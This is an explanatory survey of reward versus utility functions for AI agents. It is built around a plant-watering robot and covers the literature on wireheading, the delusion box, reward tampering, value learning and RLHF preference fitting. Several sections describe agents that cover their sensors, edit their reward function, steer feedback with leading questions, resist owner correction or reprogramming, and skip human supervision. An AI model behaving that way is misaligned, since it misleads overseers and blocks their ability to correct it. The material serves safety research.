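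Taking the picture has an expected reward of 0, because +0.4 and −0.4 are equally likely. The picture is useful only because the robot can act on it. Suppose that when the picture is pale, the robot pours from a watering can that always works. The expected utility then rises from 0.1 to 1, for a reward of 0.9 and a total of 1. The policy's expected total is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 1 = 0.95. This is correct because the soil now stays dry only on the 5% of mornings when the hose failed and the picture was wrongly dark.

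Changing the reference policy changes the rewards for single steps but not the resulting choices. Two such reward functions differ by a form of potential-based shaping, in which the potential is the difference between the two policies' expected utilities.

### The agent's probabilities become part of the reward

The utility function in this example only assigns 1 to wet soil and 0 to dry soil. The reward function also depends on how reliable the hose and the camera are. If the camera were right only six times in ten, the reward for the picture would be +0.1 or −0.1, even though the owner's goal would be the same.

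This matters if the probabilities are wrong. Suppose a second pour would certainly leave the soil wet but waste water that the owner values at 0.2. After a dark picture from the good camera, pouring again would change the expected utility from 0.9 to 0.8, so the reward for pouring again is −0.1. If the camera deteriorates and is right only six times in ten, pouring again would raise the expected utility from 0.6 to 0.8. A robot that maximises the old reward still wouldn't pour again, but one that maximises expected utility and has learned about the fault would.

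Errors about unfinished histories are less serious in tasks of a fixed length, because a bad intermediate estimate cancels out of the total if the robot doesn't revise it between one reward and the next. But a robot that calculates its own rewards may revise its estimate without seeing anything new. Suppose it counts a dark picture as 0.9, then works out that reflections make 0.6 the right figure. If it measures its next reward from 0.6, the total is 0.3 too high.

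The proof of equivalence rules this out by assuming that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning it immediately works out everything that follows from its evidence. Real agents cannot do this, so the two ways of stating a goal may lead them to behave differently.

### Endless tasks

When a task has no end, we can still turn a bounded reward with a fixed discount factor into a utility by setting each world's utility to the discounted return of its endless history. If every reward lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, every utility lies between −10 and 10. At any point in the task, expected utility is a fixed amount from past rewards plus a positive multiple of the expected future return, so both rank policies the same way.

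To convert a utility into a discounted reward, we again use the change in expected utility, but divide it by γᵐ⁻¹ at step m to cancel the discount. This works if the largest difference that the agent's choice of policy can still make to expected utility after m steps shrinks towards 0 as m grows, whatever happened in those steps.

Even then, the rewards may grow without limit. Suppose a watering on morning m adds 0.99ᵐ⁻¹ to the utility, which therefore never exceeds 100. With a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for that watering has to be (0.99/0.9)ᵐ⁻¹ = 1.1ᵐ⁻¹, or about 13,800 on morning 101. A discount factor of 0.99 avoids this, because every watering then gets a reward of 1. But if a watering on morning m adds 1/m², the rewards grow without limit for every fixed discount factor below 1, although the utility never exceeds about 1.64.

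Unbounded utilities are a more serious problem than unbounded rewards. De Blanc considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis about its environment. Under further assumptions, one of which de Blanc calls perhaps "not-so-plausible", the expected utility of every policy is undefined if the agent's utility function is unbounded.

Wyeth and Hutter raise the further difficulty that the interaction may stop. If the robot breaks down, its rewards up to that point still have a sum, but a utility function on endless histories is undefined for a history that stops. The designer can assign utilities to stopped histories directly, or she can treat what would have followed as unknown and cautiously assume the worst continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation adds nothing, so the value is the sum so far. If rewards can be negative, the value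 is lower than that sum.

### Never taking an action

Some utility functions violate the condition that later choices matter less and less. Suppose that each morning the robot either waters the plant (action a) or sprays it with pesticide (action b). The pesticide could harm the owner's cat, so the utility is 1 if the robot never takes b, and 0 if it ever does. However many mornings the robot has only watered the plant, spraying it the next morning would still reduce the utility from 1 to 0.

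If the reference policy is always to take b, the construction fails. The expected utility under that policy is 0 after every history, because the robot would spray sooner or later. Every reward is therefore 0, so the robot has no reason to avoid b, even though always taking a has a utility of 1.

This result depends on the reference policy. If we use "always take a" instead, the expected utility is 1 until the robot first takes b and 0 afterwards. The reward is 1 for taking a on the first morning, and −1/γᵐ⁻¹ for first taking b on a later morning m. All other rewards are 0. The return is 1 if the robot never sprays and 0 if it ever does, which matches the owner's utility. The counterexample therefore shows only that one way of constructing a reward fails.

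However, these penalties grow without limit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty for first spraying on morning 101 is about 37,600. No bounded reward with a fixed discount factor below 1 can match this utility function, even if the reward depends on the whole history. If rewards lie between −k and k, the returns of two histories that agree for the first m steps differ by at most 2kγᵐ/(1 − γ), which approaches 0 as m grows. First spraying on a late enough morning must therefore have almost the same return as never spraying. But the owner considers this exactly as bad as first spraying on the second morning, so the return for never spraying must exceed the return for first spraying by the same amount on any morning.

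If we drop the discount, a single penalty of −1 for the first spray is enough. With the discount, the same penalty still makes "always take a" the best policy, but it can misrank other policies. Suppose the robot has to choose between two plans:

- The first plan leads to a spray on morning 50 for certain, and to none before that. It has a utility of 0 and a return of −0.9⁴⁹, or about −0.006.
- The second plan has a 10% chance of a spray on the first morning and no risk afterwards. It has a utility of 0.9 and a return of −0.1.

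The robot would choose the first plan, which is certain to do what the owner wants to avoid. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove a general result of this kind for reward machines, which use a finite memory to determine the reward. In some environments, whatever discounted reward machine the designer chooses, some transition probabilities make a policy optimal for the reward but not for the goal. This holds both when the goal is never to reach a bad state and when it is eventually to reach a good one. A designer who doesn't know the probabilities therefore cannot always choose a reward whose optimal policies are sure to be optimal for the goal.

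### Taking an action infinitely often

Suppose instead that the utility is 1 if the robot takes action a infinitely often and 0 if it eventually stops. No finite history affects this utility, because a robot that has taken a every day for a century may still stop tomorrow, and one that has never taken it may start. If the reference policy always takes a, or always takes b, its expected utility is the same after every history, so every reward after the first step is 0.

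Changing the reference policy cannot solve this problem, because no rewards have sums that match the utility on every endless history. If such rewards existed, with or without a discount, the robot could take a until its running total exceeded ⅔, which must happen eventually because taking a forever has a utility of 1. It could then take b until the total fell below ⅓, which must also happen because taking b forever from that point has a utility of 0. If it kept alternating, it would take a infinitely often, so its total would have to approach 1, but the total would keep falling below ⅓.

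| Utility of an endless history | Bounded rewards with a fixed discount below 1 | Any rewards whose sum converges |
|---|---|---|
| Number of waterings, with each morning counting 0.9 times as much as the last | can match it | can match it |
| 1 if the robot never takes b, otherwise 0 | cannot | can match it |
| 1 if the robot takes a infinitely often, otherwise 0 | cannot | cannot |

Rewards can still be useful for such goals if the designer only needs a good policy. Alur and colleagues call a translation optimality-preserving if every policy optimal for the new objective is also optimal for the original one. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) gives such a translation into average rewards for ω-regular goals, a class that includes taking an action infinitely often. If each watering earns a reward of 1, a robot that waters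 every day has a higher average reward than one that waters every tenth day. The owner considers the two robots equally good, so she is satisfied with the one that waters every day.

Utility functions that depend on the distant future can also leave an agent with no optimal policy. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step is always better, but never pressing is worth nothing, so no policy is optimal. They avoid this by requiring the utility function to be continuous, meaning here that two histories have nearly equal utilities if they agree for long enough. Continuity guarantees an optimal policy, but one can exist without it. The owner who wants no pesticide has a discontinuous utility function, and "always take a" is still optimal.

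### Utilities over propositions

So far, we have assumed that a utility function over the world assigns a number to each complete world. Demski (2020) argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* that this is unnecessary. He criticises "reductive utility", the view that worlds are complete physical descriptions of the universe and that an agent must be able to compute the utility of each one. If the universe consists of quarks, the utility function then has to define the plant and the carpet in terms of quarks. One problem is that the agent would have to rewrite its goal whenever its understanding of physics changed.

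The alternative comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, who worked on it in the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that Jeffrey assigns both probabilities and desirabilities to propositions, such as "the plant has water". If we divide a proposition p into mutually exclusive ways in which it could be true, p₁, p₂ and so on, its desirability is their average, weighted by probability:

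Des(p) = the sum, over all i, of Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

Suppose "the plant has water and the carpet is dry" has a desirability of 10, and "the plant has water and the carpet is wet" has 6. If the carpet stays dry in 75% of the cases where the plant has water, the desirability of "the plant has water" is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9. We could divide the wet-carpet case further. If a stain that washes out has a desirability of 8, a permanent one has 4, and they are equally likely, the average is still 6. In Bolker's version, every proposition can be divided further, so no description is complete. The owner only needs her desirabilities to stay consistent however she divides the cases.

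Leonard Savage's better-known theory, by contrast, requires outcomes that specify everything the agent cares about. If watering is worth more on a hot day, the outcome must be "the plant gets water on a hot day". But Savage also assumes that the agent has preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including one that produces this outcome when the day is cold. Jeffrey's theory does not require preferences about such impossible combinations. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out the further advantage that an agent can assign probabilities to its own actions, because "I will water the plant" is also a proposition.

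"The picture is dark" and "the soil is wet" are both propositions too, so the theory allows goals about observations as well as goals about the world. An owner who cares only about the soil assigns the same desirability to "the soil is wet and the picture is dark" as to "the soil is wet and the picture is pale". An owner who cares only about the picture is indifferent between wet and dry soil whenever the picture is the same.

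Demski also uses the theory to handle discontinuous utilities. Suppose pressing a button is worth 10 on any day, and never pressing it is worth −10. If the button is never pressed, a program that reads through the world day by day can never confirm this, so it cannot compute that world's utility. But an agent can still calculate an expected utility by estimating how likely it is to press the button. Suppose it starts with a 10% probability of never pressing it, 45% of pressing it on the first day, 22.5% on the second, and so on, halving each day. The expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. After one day without a press it falls to about 6.4, and after three days to about 0.6. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so the agent does so.

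Bolker proved that preferences between propositions have a representation of this kind if they are complete, transitive and continuous and satisfy two further axioms. One of these, averaging, requires "p or q" to rank between p and q when the two cannot both be true. One disadvantage is that the representation is less unique than Savage's. Without further assumptions, the same preferences may fit two probability functions that disagree about which of two propositions is more likely.

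A reviewer of Demski's essay accepted the problem about physics but doubted that the theory solves it, because the essay doesn't explain what language the propositions belong to or how the agent should revise their desirabilities. The reviewer also gave an example in which the estimates can't be computed. Someone picks a computer program at random, and the button gets pressed on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. We can calculate the probability of a press by any given day, but no program can compute the probability that a press ever happens. In reply to criticism of the essay, Demski separated three claims that it had combined: that beliefs can apply directly to events, that utilities can too, and that uncomputable utilities then seem less strange. The first two could still hold for an agent whose utilities are all computable.

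## What does an agent pursue when it can change what it observes?

An agent whose score depends only on what its sensors show can raise that score by interfering with the sensors, while an agent whose score depends on its best estimate of how the world is usually gains nothing by doing so. A designer can build either kind of agent with rewards, so choosing between a reward function and a utility function does not determine which kind results.

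### The covered lens

Suppose the plant-watering robot has time for one more action before it takes a picture. It can water the plant, which gives the plant a 90% chance of being healthy, or tape a photograph of a green plant over its camera, which leaves that chance at 50%. When the camera is uncovered, a healthy plant looks green 90% of the time and an unhealthy one 10% of the time.

If the robot waters the plant, the probability of a green picture is

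0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

A robot that gets a reward of 1 for a green picture covers the lens, because the picture is then certain to be green. Its expected reward is 1, against 0.82 for watering the plant. A robot with a utility of 1 for a healthy plant and 0 otherwise waters the plant, because its expected utility is 0.9 if it waters and 0.5 if it covers the lens.

The robot never observes the plant's health directly, but its reward can be the plant's expected health given everything the robot has observed and done. After watering, a green picture raises the probability that the plant is healthy to 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988, and a brown picture lowers it to 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. Weighted by how likely each picture is, the average is 0.9. After covering the lens, the robot knows that the picture would be green whether or not the plant is healthy, so the probability stays at 0.5. Watering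 therefore has the higher expected reward, and the robot waters the plant.

The reward has to take the robot's actions into account. If it used only the picture and assumed an even prior chance that the plant was healthy, a green picture would always earn 0.9 and a brown one 0.1. Watering would then earn 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.756 on average, less than the 0.9 for covering the lens.

| What the robot maximises | Water the plant | Cover the lens |
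|---|---|---|
| Chance of a green picture | 0.82 | 1 |
| Plant health | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Expected plant health, given only the picture | 0.756 | 0.9 |
| Expected plant health, given the whole history | 0.9 | 0.5 |

### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study a general version of the covered lens. They give agents modelled on AIXI a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. Each of the agent's actions includes a short program, and the box applies that program to whatever the environment sends. They compare four agents:

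- The reinforcement-learning agent receives a reward as part of each observation. It programs the box to report the highest possible reward.
- The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations meet a goal, and prefers to get it sooner. It programs the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that meets the goal.
- The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It makes the box produce something predictable.
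- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can. The box would hide the observations it needs, so it does not use the box consistently.

The first three agents use the box only if they are confident enough that it exists. Suppose the reinforcement-learning agent believes the box exists with probability p, and expects an average reward of r without using it. Using the box is worth at least p, because the reward is 1 if the box exists and cannot be below 0 if it doesn't. Not using it is worth at most pr + (1 − p), so the agent will use the box if p is above 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.82, as for the robot that waters the plant, this threshold is about 0.85.

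The goal-seeking agent's threshold can be much lower, because the value of its goal halves with every step of delay. If it could get a green picture in one step with the box or in four steps by watering, it would use the box at any probability above 1/8.

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments" rather than as theorems. Their argument about the knowledge-seeking agent covers a version that already knows its environment, and they expect that a version that has to learn its environment would behave similarly. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

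Many writers call this behaviour wireheading. Hibbard traces the name to experiments in the 1950s in which rats neglected to eat in order to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres. Ring and Orseau point out that the reinforcement-learning agent only has to replace its reward, so it can still observe everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see their environment, like the robot with its lens covered.

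A deluded agent may still care about one thing in the world, its own survival. Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite an agent's code. In a simple case where the only possible replacement is a useless program, they argue that the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to keep its code intact. A robot with a photograph over its lens could likewise have a reason to stop its owner from reprogramming it.

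Sensors can also be wrong without any interference. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* studies agents whose observed reward sometimes differs from the true one. For example, the picture might look green whenever the plant stands behind a green curtain. A robot rewarded for green pictures would learn to put the plant there, without ever touching the camera. The paper finds that traditional methods do badly on such problems, even when they try to compensate for the errors. One remedy is to give the agent richer data, such as the owner's reports on the plant.

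### Utilities based on a learned model

Hibbard proposed model-based utility functions, which score the hidden states of a learned model, to solve this problem. He compares this to an owner caring about dogs that are out of sight in the kitchen. The owner judges how the dogs are from what he knows, and a film about happy dogs would not change his opinion.

Hibbard proves that one such agent would not delude itself. Its environment contains three on/off variables, which run through a repeating sequence with a 1% chance of an error at each step. The agent can observe two of the variables or replace those observations with values it chooses. It gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches the third, which it never observes.

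The agent can usually work out the third variable by watching the first two. It keeps watching because, if it replaced its observations, it would have to rely on its memory of the sequence, and its guesses would get worse as errors built up.

The plant-watering robot has a similar reason to keep its lens clear if it can act on the picture. Suppose it has watered the plant once and can do so again after taking a picture. Too much water can harm a healthy plant, so assume that a second watering always leaves the plant healthy with probability 0.9. Without a useful picture, the robot can do no better than 0.9. With one, it can leave the plant alone if the picture is green and water it again if the picture is brown, which gives

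0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.9 = 0.972.

Keeping the lens clear is therefore worth 0.072. But it is worth nothing once the robot has no more decisions to make. Even a tiny benefit, such as protecting the lens from dust, would then be a reason to cover it. Similarly, Hibbard notes that once an agent has an accurate model of an environment without chance, it no longer needs to observe that environment.

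Hibbard gives examples, not a proof about a broad class of agents. Some utility functions over the world don't prevent wireheading, and *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues that some assign high utility to self-delusion. The camera is part of the world too, so "the camera shows a green plant" is a goal about the world, and covering the lens achieves it. Hibbard's reasoning applies only when utility depends on what the sensors measure, not on their readings.

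### Changing the reward function

The robot might also be able to change how it scores the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with a reward function from tampering with its input. Covering the lens changes the input. If the robot can edit the file that stores its reward function, it could instead make every outcome earn 1.

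Whether the agent has a reason to edit the file depends on which function it uses to evaluate the future. Editing looks perfect if the agent uses the function it will have later, but achieves nothing if it uses its current function, because the plant's chance of being healthy remains 0.5. Everitt and colleagues analyse agents that judge possible futures by their current reward function.

| Plan | Score if the function rewards green pictures | Score if it rewards plant health |
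|---|---|---|
| Water the plant | 0.82 | 0.9 |
| Cover the lens | 1 | 0.5 |
| Edit the function, judged by the edited function | 1 | 1 |
| Edit the function, judged by the current function | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The designer has to deal with both problems, because solving one doesn't solve the other. A robot that judges outcomes by its current function loses the reason to edit the file, but it still covers the lens if that function rewards green pictures. Rewarding plant health instead removes the reason to cover the lens, but the robot still edits the file if it judges by the edited function. Hibbard also proves that, under some common assumptions, an agent will not choose to modify its own utility function.

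The disadvantage is that the robot may resist corrections. Suppose the owner realises at ten o'clock that the plant is a cactus and wants to change the function so that the robot leaves it dry. The change would lead to a worse result by the robot's current function, so the robot has a reason to prevent it. The designer could have the robot plan as if the function would never change. It would then have no reason to block the owner, but it would also fail to prepare for changes, and might spend the last minutes before ten filling a can it would never use.

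Daniel Dewey proposed "value learners", agents that assign probabilities to several possible utility functions, rather than starting with a fixed one, and revise these probabilities as they learn more. A forum post, *Value learners and wireheading*, gives the example of a sandwich-delivery drone that has to judge its actions by the utility function it will have after taking them, since otherwise it would ignore what it was about to learn. The post argues that this does not permit the usual kind of wireheading, because the designer's rule for revising the probabilities determines which actions and observations can change them.

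What the agent pursues depends on the rule. Suppose the owner wants one particular plant watered and does not care about the other. It is equally likely to be the kitchen plant or the hall plant. The robot succeeds 90% of the time with the kitchen plant but 50% with the hall plant, which is hard to reach. It can ask her a neutral question, which she answers truthfully, or a leading question, which she always answers with "the kitchen".

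- If her answer determines the goal, the leading question is worth 0.9 and the neutral one ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7. The robot asks the leading question.
- If her answer is only evidence of what she already wanted, an answer to the leading question tells the robot nothing. It would water the kitchen plant and be right half the time, which is worth ½ × 0.9 = 0.45. The neutral question is still worth 0.7, so the robot asks that.

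A robot that asks a leading question chooses the answer in advance, as it does when it covers its lens. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* examines agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. Such agents may manipulate the learning process, refuse to learn, or make decisions that are worse according to every relevant reward function. The paper defines unriggability, a property that prevents an agent from steering what it learns in this way.

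### Finding the plant in the model

The designer writes a model-based utility function before the agent has learned its model, so the agent has to find what the function refers to in that model. In Hibbard's example, the function gives a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy, so the agent needs a match for both "John Smith" and his health. If nothing matches, the agent can only fail or keep learning, and if several things match, the goal is ambiguous.

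Hibbard replies that rewards also require assumptions. A designer who uses a reward signal has to assume that the signal from the environment accurately indicates what the agent should do, which means knowing a lot about the environment. But a designer who rewards green pictures at least knows exactly where the pictures are.

The match can also break down later, when an agent replaces its ontology, meaning the set of things and states that its model contains. The agent's original goal may be undefined in the new ontology, in which case the agent cannot plan to achieve the goal until it has resolved the problem. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this problem an ontological crisis and argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for resolving it.

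Suppose the robot's first model describes the plant only as healthy or unhealthy. Its next model describes the leaves and the roots separately, and the old utility function gives no value to green leaves on rotting roots. The robot has two ways of watering:

| Method | Green leaves, sound roots | Green leaves, rotting roots | Dead plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy watering | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Light watering | 80% | 0% | 20% |

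If a plant with green leaves and rotting roots counts as healthy, heavy watering is worth 1 and light watering 0.8. If such a plant counts as unhealthy, heavy watering is worth 0.6 and the robot should water lightly. The old utility function doesn't specify which is correct, because it wasn't defined in terms of leaves or roots. A reward for green pictures avoids this problem, since a picture is green or brown in either model.

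A stable model can still be wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts that model-based utilities require an accurate model, but points out that an agent with an inaccurate one would fail seriously in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

The robot can go wrong if its reward is calculated from a faulty model. Suppose the model ignores the possibility that something is covering the lens and treats each picture as independent evidence. If the robot covers the lens and takes two pictures, both are green, and the model's estimate of the plant's health rises from 0.5 to 0.988. Watering still earns an average of 0.9. A robot that planned with this model would not expect to gain by covering the lens, because the model predicts a green picture only half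 the time. But a robot that learned by trial and error could discover that covering the lens earns more than watering.

### Rewards that the agent never perceives

An agent may care about something it rarely or never observes. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to prevent malaria in Africa, though she may never see the result. Kosoy asks when an agent can learn to pursue such a goal.

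One approach replaces the hidden reward with its expected value given the history, as with the robot's estimate of the plant's health. Kosoy shows that this leaves every policy's expected return unchanged for any fixed discount factor below 1. However, it changes the agent's regret, which researchers use to measure how well an agent learns. Regret is the difference between the agent's expected return and that of an ideal agent that knows the true environment from the start.

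In Kosoy's example, an agent chooses between two actions at each step. One leads to a reward of 1 and the other to 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which and always observes the same thing. The reward for the first step is 0.5. If each possibility is equally likely and the discount factor is 0.9, every policy has an expected return of 5. An ideal agent that knew the right action would earn 0.5 + 9 = 9.5, so the regret is 4.5. If we replace the hidden reward with its expected value, even the ideal agent earns 0.5 at every step, so the regret is 0 although the agent has learned nothing.

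No experiment could ever tell this agent whether it had earned 1 or 0. Kosoy rules out such cases by defining states through their observable consequences. An "instrumental state" specifies how likely each observation would be after any sequence of actions, so two states that no experiment could distinguish are the same state and have the same reward. An instrumental reward function has to satisfy two conditions:

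- It is continuous, which means that tiny changes in these probabilities do not make the reward jump.
- It is affine, which here means that the reward of a random mixture of two states is the average of their rewards, weighted by probability.

Kosoy proves that every such function corresponds to an experiment, and that every suitable experiment defines such a function. The experiment must eventually end in every environment and produce a bounded score. The average score equals the reward of the state when the experiment began. The agent doesn't have to run the experiment constantly, and running it may work against the agent's goals. In one example, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look at them, but this makes the machinery inside move chaotically and ruin them.

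What the robot does depends on which experiment defines the reward. If the experiment is to take a picture and score 1 for green, covering the lens still earns a reward of 1. If the experiment is to remove anything on the lens and then take a picture, the reward is 0.82 after watering and 0.5 after covering the lens, so the robot waters the plant. An instrumental reward function can therefore prevent this kind of delusion, but only if the designer chooses an experiment that the robot cannot rig beforehand.

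Kosoy also proves that an agent can learn to do well with such rewards if it always observes the state, even though it may not know the state's reward. For example, a robot might have to sort gold and silver balls by weight without knowing which metal is heavier. Kosoy assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that the experiments have a bounded average length, and that no mistake does permanent damage.

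Under these conditions, average regret per step approaches 0 as the discount factor γ approaches 1. It shrinks roughly with the cube root of 1 − γ, compared with the square root when the agent perceives its rewards. If 1 − γ is one in a million, the cube root is 0.01 and the square root is 0.001. (These figures leave out constants and logarithms.)

The agent's own destruction is a difficult case because it is usually permanent. Consider a bodyguard robot that can save someone only by blocking a bullet with its body. If the robot observes nothing after it is destroyed, then "destroyed, and the person lived" and "destroyed, and the person died" are the same instrumental state. They have the same reward, so the robot has no reason to prefer the first. Allowing different rewards for the two outcomes would remove Kosoy's guarantee that the agent can learn. Another possibility is an external adviser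 who knows which irreversible actions are worth taking, but Kosoy leaves the proof for later work.

### General utility functions for AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's rewards with a utility function on histories, partly because of the argument that an agent like AIXI would seek power to secure its rewards, whatever form they took. A utility function that users can specify might avoid this power-seeking.

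This change does not by itself prevent delusion, because a utility function on histories can still count green pictures. But such a function can instead add up the plant's expected health after each step, with a discount. That sum is continuous, so an optimal policy exists.

AIXI considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, and some of these programs stop making predictions. No algorithm can identify all of them in advance, so the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. The usual interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this, and propose that it could instead represent complete ignorance about what comes next. They then evaluate a policy by assuming the worst possible distribution of the missing probability.

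The interpretation can change what the agent does. In one example, a safe action always earns 1. A risky action earns 2, but each time the agent takes it, the interaction has a ½ probability of stopping before the reward arrives. Rewards count for ½ on the first step, ¼ on the second and so on.

- If stopping means death, always taking the risky action is worth 2 × (¼ + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = ⅔. Always taking the safe action is worth 1, so the agent plays safe.
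- If stopping means ignorance, the agent assumes the lowest possible reward from then on. The only rewards in this environment are 1 and 2, so it assumes 1 per step. This adds another ⅔, and the risky action is worth 4/3. The agent takes the risk.

The two interpretations would agree if 0 were also a possible reward. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work by Martin, Everitt and Hutter, which found that agents that receive only negative rewards may behave suicidally, because dying ends their losses.

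Assuming the worst also has a computational advantage. Suppose the utility function is continuous and never negative, and a program can approximate it from below with steadily rising estimates. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a program can then approximate the value of the best policy in the same way. Such an approximation can be impossible if stopping means death and some rewards are negative. It may also be impossible if utility is based on expected plant health, because computing that expectation requires probabilities conditional on the robot's history, which often cannot be approximated from below even when the original probabilities can.

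## What is lost when comparisons are fitted with a reward function?

Developers rarely write a language model's reward function by hand, because nobody can list in advance everything that makes an answer good. Instead, they fit one to the choices human raters make when comparing answers. The fitted function gives every answer a number, so it ranks every pair, including pairs that the raters could not compare or disagreed about. The numbers may reflect what the raters expected or failed to see as well as what they wanted.

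### From choices to rewards

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes three stages:

1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick one.
2. A reward model learns to predict their choices.
3. Developers fine-tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Fitting a reward function to comparisons assumes that each rater has a preference, that the rater's choice reveals it, and that pooling the choices recovers the truth when raters disagree. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that these assumptions hold to varying degrees, and that some choices reflect no preference.

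The second stage usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that a rater chooses answer x over answer y to

P(x over y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Here σ is the logistic function. If the two rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. The answer with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the gap is 1, and 88% if the gap is 2. Developers choose the r that makes the observed choices as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on the gaps, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them.

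The gap between two answers' fitted rewards measures how consistently raters choose one over the other, not how strongly they prefer it. If 99% of raters pick the answer without a spelling mistake, the gap is 4.6, even if the mistake hardly bothers anyone.

### Which choices fit the model

The odds of x over y are the share of raters who choose x divided by the share who choose y. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a reward function can match the choices exactly if and only if each answer x can be assigned a positive number h(x) such that the odds of x over y equal h(x)/h(y) for every pair. The odds of x over z must then equal the odds of x over y times the odds of y over z. If raters choose x over y 73% of the time and y over z 73% of the time, they must choose x over z 88% of the time.

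If majority preferences form a cycle, no reward function r can give the preferred option a higher reward in every comparison. For example, if most raters choose x over y, y over z and z over x, the rewards would have to satisfy r(x) > r(y) > r(z) > r(x), which is impossible.

Developers can still fit a reward function to such data. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the fit makes the predicted shares as close as possible to the real ones on average, with more weight on pairs that raters compared more often. The result therefore depends on which pairs the developers chose to show. Suppose each answer in the cycle beats the next 60% of the time. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the three answers get equal rewards. If they never compare x with z, the model predicts that x beats z 69% of the time, although 60% of raters would choose z.

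### A pair that raters cannot compare

Method X is better for an owner's plant, and method Y is better for her carpet. She finds them incomparable, and still does when X is slightly improved. Suppose many raters share her preferences but have to choose. They split evenly between X and Y, but choose the improved X over the original 73% of the time, perhaps because 46% of them notice the improvement and the rest pick at random.

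The Bradley–Terry model fitted to these two results gives X and Y the same reward and the improved X a reward higher by 1. It therefore predicts that raters will choose the improved X over Y 73% of the time. But if raters cannot compare the improved X with Y either, they should still choose it about half the time.

| Pair | Share if X and Y are incomparable | Prediction from the first two rows | Best fit to all three rows |
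|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 50% | 50% | 42% |
| Improved X over X | 73% | 73% | 65% |
| Improved X over Y | 50% | 73% | 58% |

The last column assumes equal numbers of comparisons for each pair. Collecting the missing comparison does not solve the problem, because the best fit gets all three shares wrong. It also ranks Y above X, although the raters were evenly split.

Developers could tell the two explanations apart in several ways:

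- They could ask raters to compare the improved X with Y. In 100 comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model predicts about 73 choices of the improved X and incomparability predicts about 50, give or take 5.
- They could put the same question to the same rater twice. A share near one half might come from two groups of raters, one devoted to plants and the other to carpets, who can all compare X and Y easily. Those raters would repeat their answers, while raters who cannot compare the methods would often switch.
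- They could make the improvement larger. Some raters may have a single scale but fail to notice small differences on it. A large enough improvement to X would win them over, whereas the owner would remain undecided as long as Y was better for the carpet.
- They could let raters decline to choose.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference datasets seldom allow raters to prefer neither answer, because such a response seems to convey no useful information. A single "tie" button would not be enough, because raters need separate ways to report that two answers are equally good and that they cannot compare them. Suppose a rater cannot compare Y with either X or an improved version of X, and marks both pairs as ties. If developers treat ties as equal rewards, both versions of X must have the same reward as Y, so the improved version cannot rank above the original.

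### The safety argument against forced choices

In December 2025, Benavoli and colleagues argued that forced choices make a rational person look unreliable, and that this could lead an AI system to avoid human supervision. In their model, a person who cares about two things makes each forced choice by weighting the two, but the weight varies between choices.

The owner scores the improved X at 9 for the plant and 2 for the carpet, and Y at 3 and 7, so she picks the improved X whenever the plant's weight is above 5/11. If that weight averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, she does so about 59% of the time. She never picks the original X over the improved one. Her choices vary only when there is a trade-off, but an observer who assumes she has a single utility function will attribute the variation to error.

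Suppose the robot is certain that the improved X is worth 5.5 to her and Y is worth 5, the averages of the two scores. Letting her decide has an expected value of 0.59 × 5.5 + 0.41 × 5 = 5.3, which is less than the 5.5 the robot expects from using the improved X at once, so it doesn't ask her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty about a person's utility never does best by deferring to someone whose choices seem noisy. If the robot instead represents both of a rational person's utilities, no other action is better than deferring.

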